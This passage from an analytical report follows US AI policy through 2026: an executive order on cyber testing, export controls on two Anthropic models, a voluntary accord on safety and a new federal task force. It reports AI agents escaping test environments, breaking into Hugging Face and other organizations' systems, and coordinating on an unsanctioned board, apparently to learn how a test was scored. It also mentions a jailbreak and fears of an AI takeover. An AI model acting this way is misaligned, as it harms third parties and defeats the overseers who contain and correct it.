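David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI and crypto adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, also spoke with Trump in the hours before the signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was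 something "doomers" wanted, a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. But OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The postponement lasted twelve days, though Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) had described it as indefinite. Officials who took the risks of frontier models seriously, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, still wanted the order. Some of Trump's own supporters wanted to go well beyond the draft. Days before the canceled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

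Trump signed the order privately on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR called it a scaled-back version, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked May draft. The most important known change cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which partly addressed Sacks' complaint about delay but left the rest of the system in place.

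### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of the order is about defending the government's computers. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen military and civilian systems and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

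Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model still in development meets the NSA's threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners." The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as critical infrastructure operators can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before everyone else has it.

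A developer can decline at any stage. Section 3(c) also bars reading the section to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump did not specify what should happen if a test shows a model is dangerous.

Some critics thought this too weak to matter. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that developers would behave differently, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. A Jones Walker analysis objected that the reviewers cannot reject a model, and took the cut from 90 days to 30 as evidence that the administration saw the review as a burden on competitiveness. That inference is open to question, since a month may be enough for cyber tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released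 six models within three months, so a longer window might also have left a small review staff with a backlog.

Others doubted that the framework was really voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) described the review as "not-so 'voluntary'." Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but acknowledged that officials, by helping to choose trusted partners, could favor some companies over others using a classified test that the public cannot inspect. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that Trump had rejected an "FDA for AI" while building the structure a mandatory system would need. These criticisms can be right because a company with no legal duty to cooperate may still fear what officials could do to it under other laws.

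### Comparison with Biden's reporting rule

| | Biden's reporting rule | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Obligation | Compulsory reports on training plans, security and red-team results | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
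| Power to block a release | None | None |

Companies know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so Biden's trigger let the government ask about models that did not exist yet. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss any general-purpose model trained with fewer, however good it was at finding software flaws. Biden's order let the Commerce Department change the figure, so it could have been lowered later, and companies would still have had to report their largest computing clusters. Even so, a direct test of ability would be more reliable if developers learned to train stronger models with less computing.

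Trump's order would cover a model that is cheap to train and good at hacking, but only if its developer offers it for testing. It would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The order also does not address systems that act without permission, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

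### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used compulsory powers against Anthropic. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours.

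Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick said he was concerned military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Sacks was more specific, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

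Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the method had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. If so, the company had already cooperated with the kind of voluntary testing that Trump's order was meant to encourage.

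The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, so some observers suspected it was singling out Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out of its building "forever."

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a license requirement immediately and without public notice. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Rozenshtein described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

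Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two weaknesses. First, Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. Second, under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers, not its code or weights. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation. But the regulations do not treat the possibility of reconstructing a program's source code as a release, so this argument would be a stretch.

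In a letter of June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis, and whether the department had followed the interagency process for controlling emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the department's export control bureau, told another House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

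The ban was over by then. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

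The ban did not breach the wording of Section 3(c). The clause prevents officials from using that section of the order to create a licensing requirement, but it does not limit powers Congress has granted elsewhere, and Lutnick used one of those powers. The ban is much harder to reconcile with the clause's purpose. Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users and, because it could not separate them from Americans, had to withdraw two commercial models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed.

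Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to establish a transparent process based on technical facts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that unless the administration accepted broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option but to issue further private, one-off directives.

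## Trump's response to calls for a slowdown, September to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident was a loss of control, a danger Trump had not discussed in his 2024 interviews.

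Other companies soon reported similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also reported that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test.

### The calls for slower development

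In the second week of September, two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. On September 12, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay proposing three steps to slow development and gain time to manage the risks. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also worried that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

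OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the proposal that weekend. On Monday Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep AI under human control.

### The posts of September 14

Trump first responded on a Sunday, blaming "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI conquering the world, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad," was a "HOAX." He likened people calling for guardrails to those who had warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax.

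In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the country already had one. He added that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China.

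In 2024 Trump had called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, but he was talking about deepfakes, which people make and use. The claim he now called a hoax was about machines acting on their own. The two views are consistent, although the phrase "all other things bad" is broad enough to include deepfakes.

### Trump's arguments and the executives' position

Trump's main argument was that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States. In his weekend post supporting Amodei, Altman had already written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and had asked for the government's help with international coordination. If other countries slowed down too, American companies would not have to give up their lead. That Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also criticized the calls for a slowdown, complaining of "fear-mongering."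 His criticism fits poorly with Trump's claim that China was happy about the calls, though China may have welcomed them privately.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump made clear he did not want much more cooperation. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

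He also argued that existing law was enough. As an example, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He did not elaborate, but he may have meant the temporary ban on Anthropic's models in June. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said Amodei and Altman could control the pace of AI themselves without a regulatory framework.

Altman's request for international coordination addresses part of this, because American prosecutors and regulators have little power over Chinese developers. Prosecutors also usually act after someone has caused harm, and Amodei was worried about an attack that might come within months and be hard to stop once it started. Some laws let the government act earlier, as it did in June when it restricted foreigners' access to two models, but that restriction did not require any company to prove that it could control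 its own agents.

Trump's third argument was commercial. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Stocks did slip that Monday on the prospect of a slower buildout, and Altman had said that pacing would be "well worth" its cost. But executives who ask for rules on their own companies presumably do not expect those rules to ruin them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A more cynical reading is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, an accusation Sacks made later in the year.

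Industry leaders disagreed about the risks. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, considered them overblown. Trump phoned Huang on September 14 while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarmism about AI. Huang had as clear a financial interest as the executives on the other side, because a slower buildout would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

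### The September accord

*Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in. A week later, he promised in the morning that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. He invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House that day, and by the evening he had published a safety agreement that he had signed.

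The other signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Most reports call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

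The signatories agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
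2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," the signatories wrote, adding that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them.

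The first layer covers both misuse and loss of control. The words about unintended hacking describe what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Fifteen days after calling an AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed a document that treats models that don't follow instructions as a practical problem for companies to manage. He could sign it without abandoning his September 14 posts, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers is far less dangerous than one that destroys humanity.

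### What "morally binding" leaves unenforced

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump, described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord has no penalties and no timeline. It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Under the fourth layer, auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for sending their findings to the government. Companies have promised to fix any controls that an auditor finds have failed, but no outsider can make them stop training or selling the model in the meantime. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public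 promise as deception, but only if it chose to bring a case.

Trump relied on the companies' self-interest instead. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, and he predicted that they would be "policing each other." Companies have reason to fear a disaster they would be blamed for, but in July the victim was Hugging Face, and a developer that does not pay for all the damage its agents cause will probably spend too little on preventing it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, similarly said that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risk.

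Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by NPR, that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so the accord may have changed little in how they operate.

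Both sides could cite OpenAI's conduct. The day before the meeting, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." Sacks, who had not signed it, wrote instead that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

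Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, thought self-regulation could work with more outside involvement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicted that the six companies would form a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The authority's thousands of members and its public-interest directors help keep a few firms from controlling it. Nguyen argued that nobody would trust six AI companies to define safety, choose the measurements and judge the results. He wanted a national laboratory or similar center to represent the concerns of security agencies, and civil society groups to name the harms that mattered most to the public.

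### "Super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. He had complained about the word "artificial" at the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025.

Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Trump's order instead gives the term the existing statutory definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Software that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence.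 Federal officials now need another way to refer to systems more capable than people, which are the systems Amodei and Altman were worried about.

Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. Trump also asked Congress to adopt the new term.

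Stanciuc (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* that in October Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy," although the order binds only agencies. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. On December 1, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would also keep it, except when referring to a frontier model at or near superintelligence in the usual sense. Giella found that most federal officials had complied, but the State and Energy Departments were still using both terms.

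### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

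Trump told the task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans," according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump did not say whether it could demand information, inspect a model or delay a release. Stan noted that it had no statutory authority or budget.

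The task force's members also have powers of their own, however. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments, so he is helping to coordinate policy with two companies he is investigating. The investigation may give both companies a stronger reason to cooperate than anything in the task force's remit.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Members decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks, covering biosecurity and dual-use applications, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and "model control and accountability." The last topic probably includes loss of control, which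 would mean that Trump's own officials chose to request a study of it a month after his hoax post.

That week the leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system covers problems that have already appeared, whereas Biden's reporting rule had required companies to describe their training plans and test results before anything went wrong. The leaders did not name a penalty for late reporting. According to a White House account of the October 15 meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

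### Trump's remarks from October to December

Trump's own language also softened. In September he put the word "guardrails" in scare quotes and named himself as the only guardrail needed. In mid-October he said that AI must not become "too super," according to the Russian state outlet RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

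On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). He might accept a weaker guardrail, such as the accord, but he did not say what regulation he would consider robust.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would go well beyond the September accord. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks, whom Axios still described as an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the regulated companies would control the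 rules. That is a real risk when companies help write the law, but Amodei's plan would also give the government a power over his own company that the accord does not.

Trump returned to the subject on December 4 while defending his new name for AI. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." Giella's account of the remark includes no mention of Amodei's plan and no explanation of what being careful would involve.

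### Explanations for the change in tone

Public opinion gave Trump a reason to sound more cautious. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published October 8, 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Trump called that idea a hoax that month, so the polls alone cannot explain why he later changed his tone.

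The midterm elections on November 3 may have made the polls harder for Trump to ignore. At the September 29 meeting, he also announced that executives would support local schools or help to lower energy costs near their data centers, which had drawn opposition from both parties. Voters still sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on election day, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). However, a purely electoral motive would have weakened after the midterms, and Trump was still urging some care a month later. Local votes about electricity, water and pollution are also weak evidence of what voters think about rogue AI.

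Industry pressure better explains the form of the accord. Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted more oversight, while Huang and Sacks wanted the government to stay out. A voluntary agreement with audits and a suggestion that legislation might follow gave each side some of what it wanted. Zuckerberg told reporters that the executives had drafted the list of principles themselves.

The continuing incidents probably mattered more to Trump's officials than to Trump. Ferguson's investigation, the October warning about late notification and Michael's reporting system all followed cases of AI agents acting outside their tests. Trump did not cite any of those cases in his cautious remarks of November and December, as Reuters, Bloomberg and Giella quoted them.
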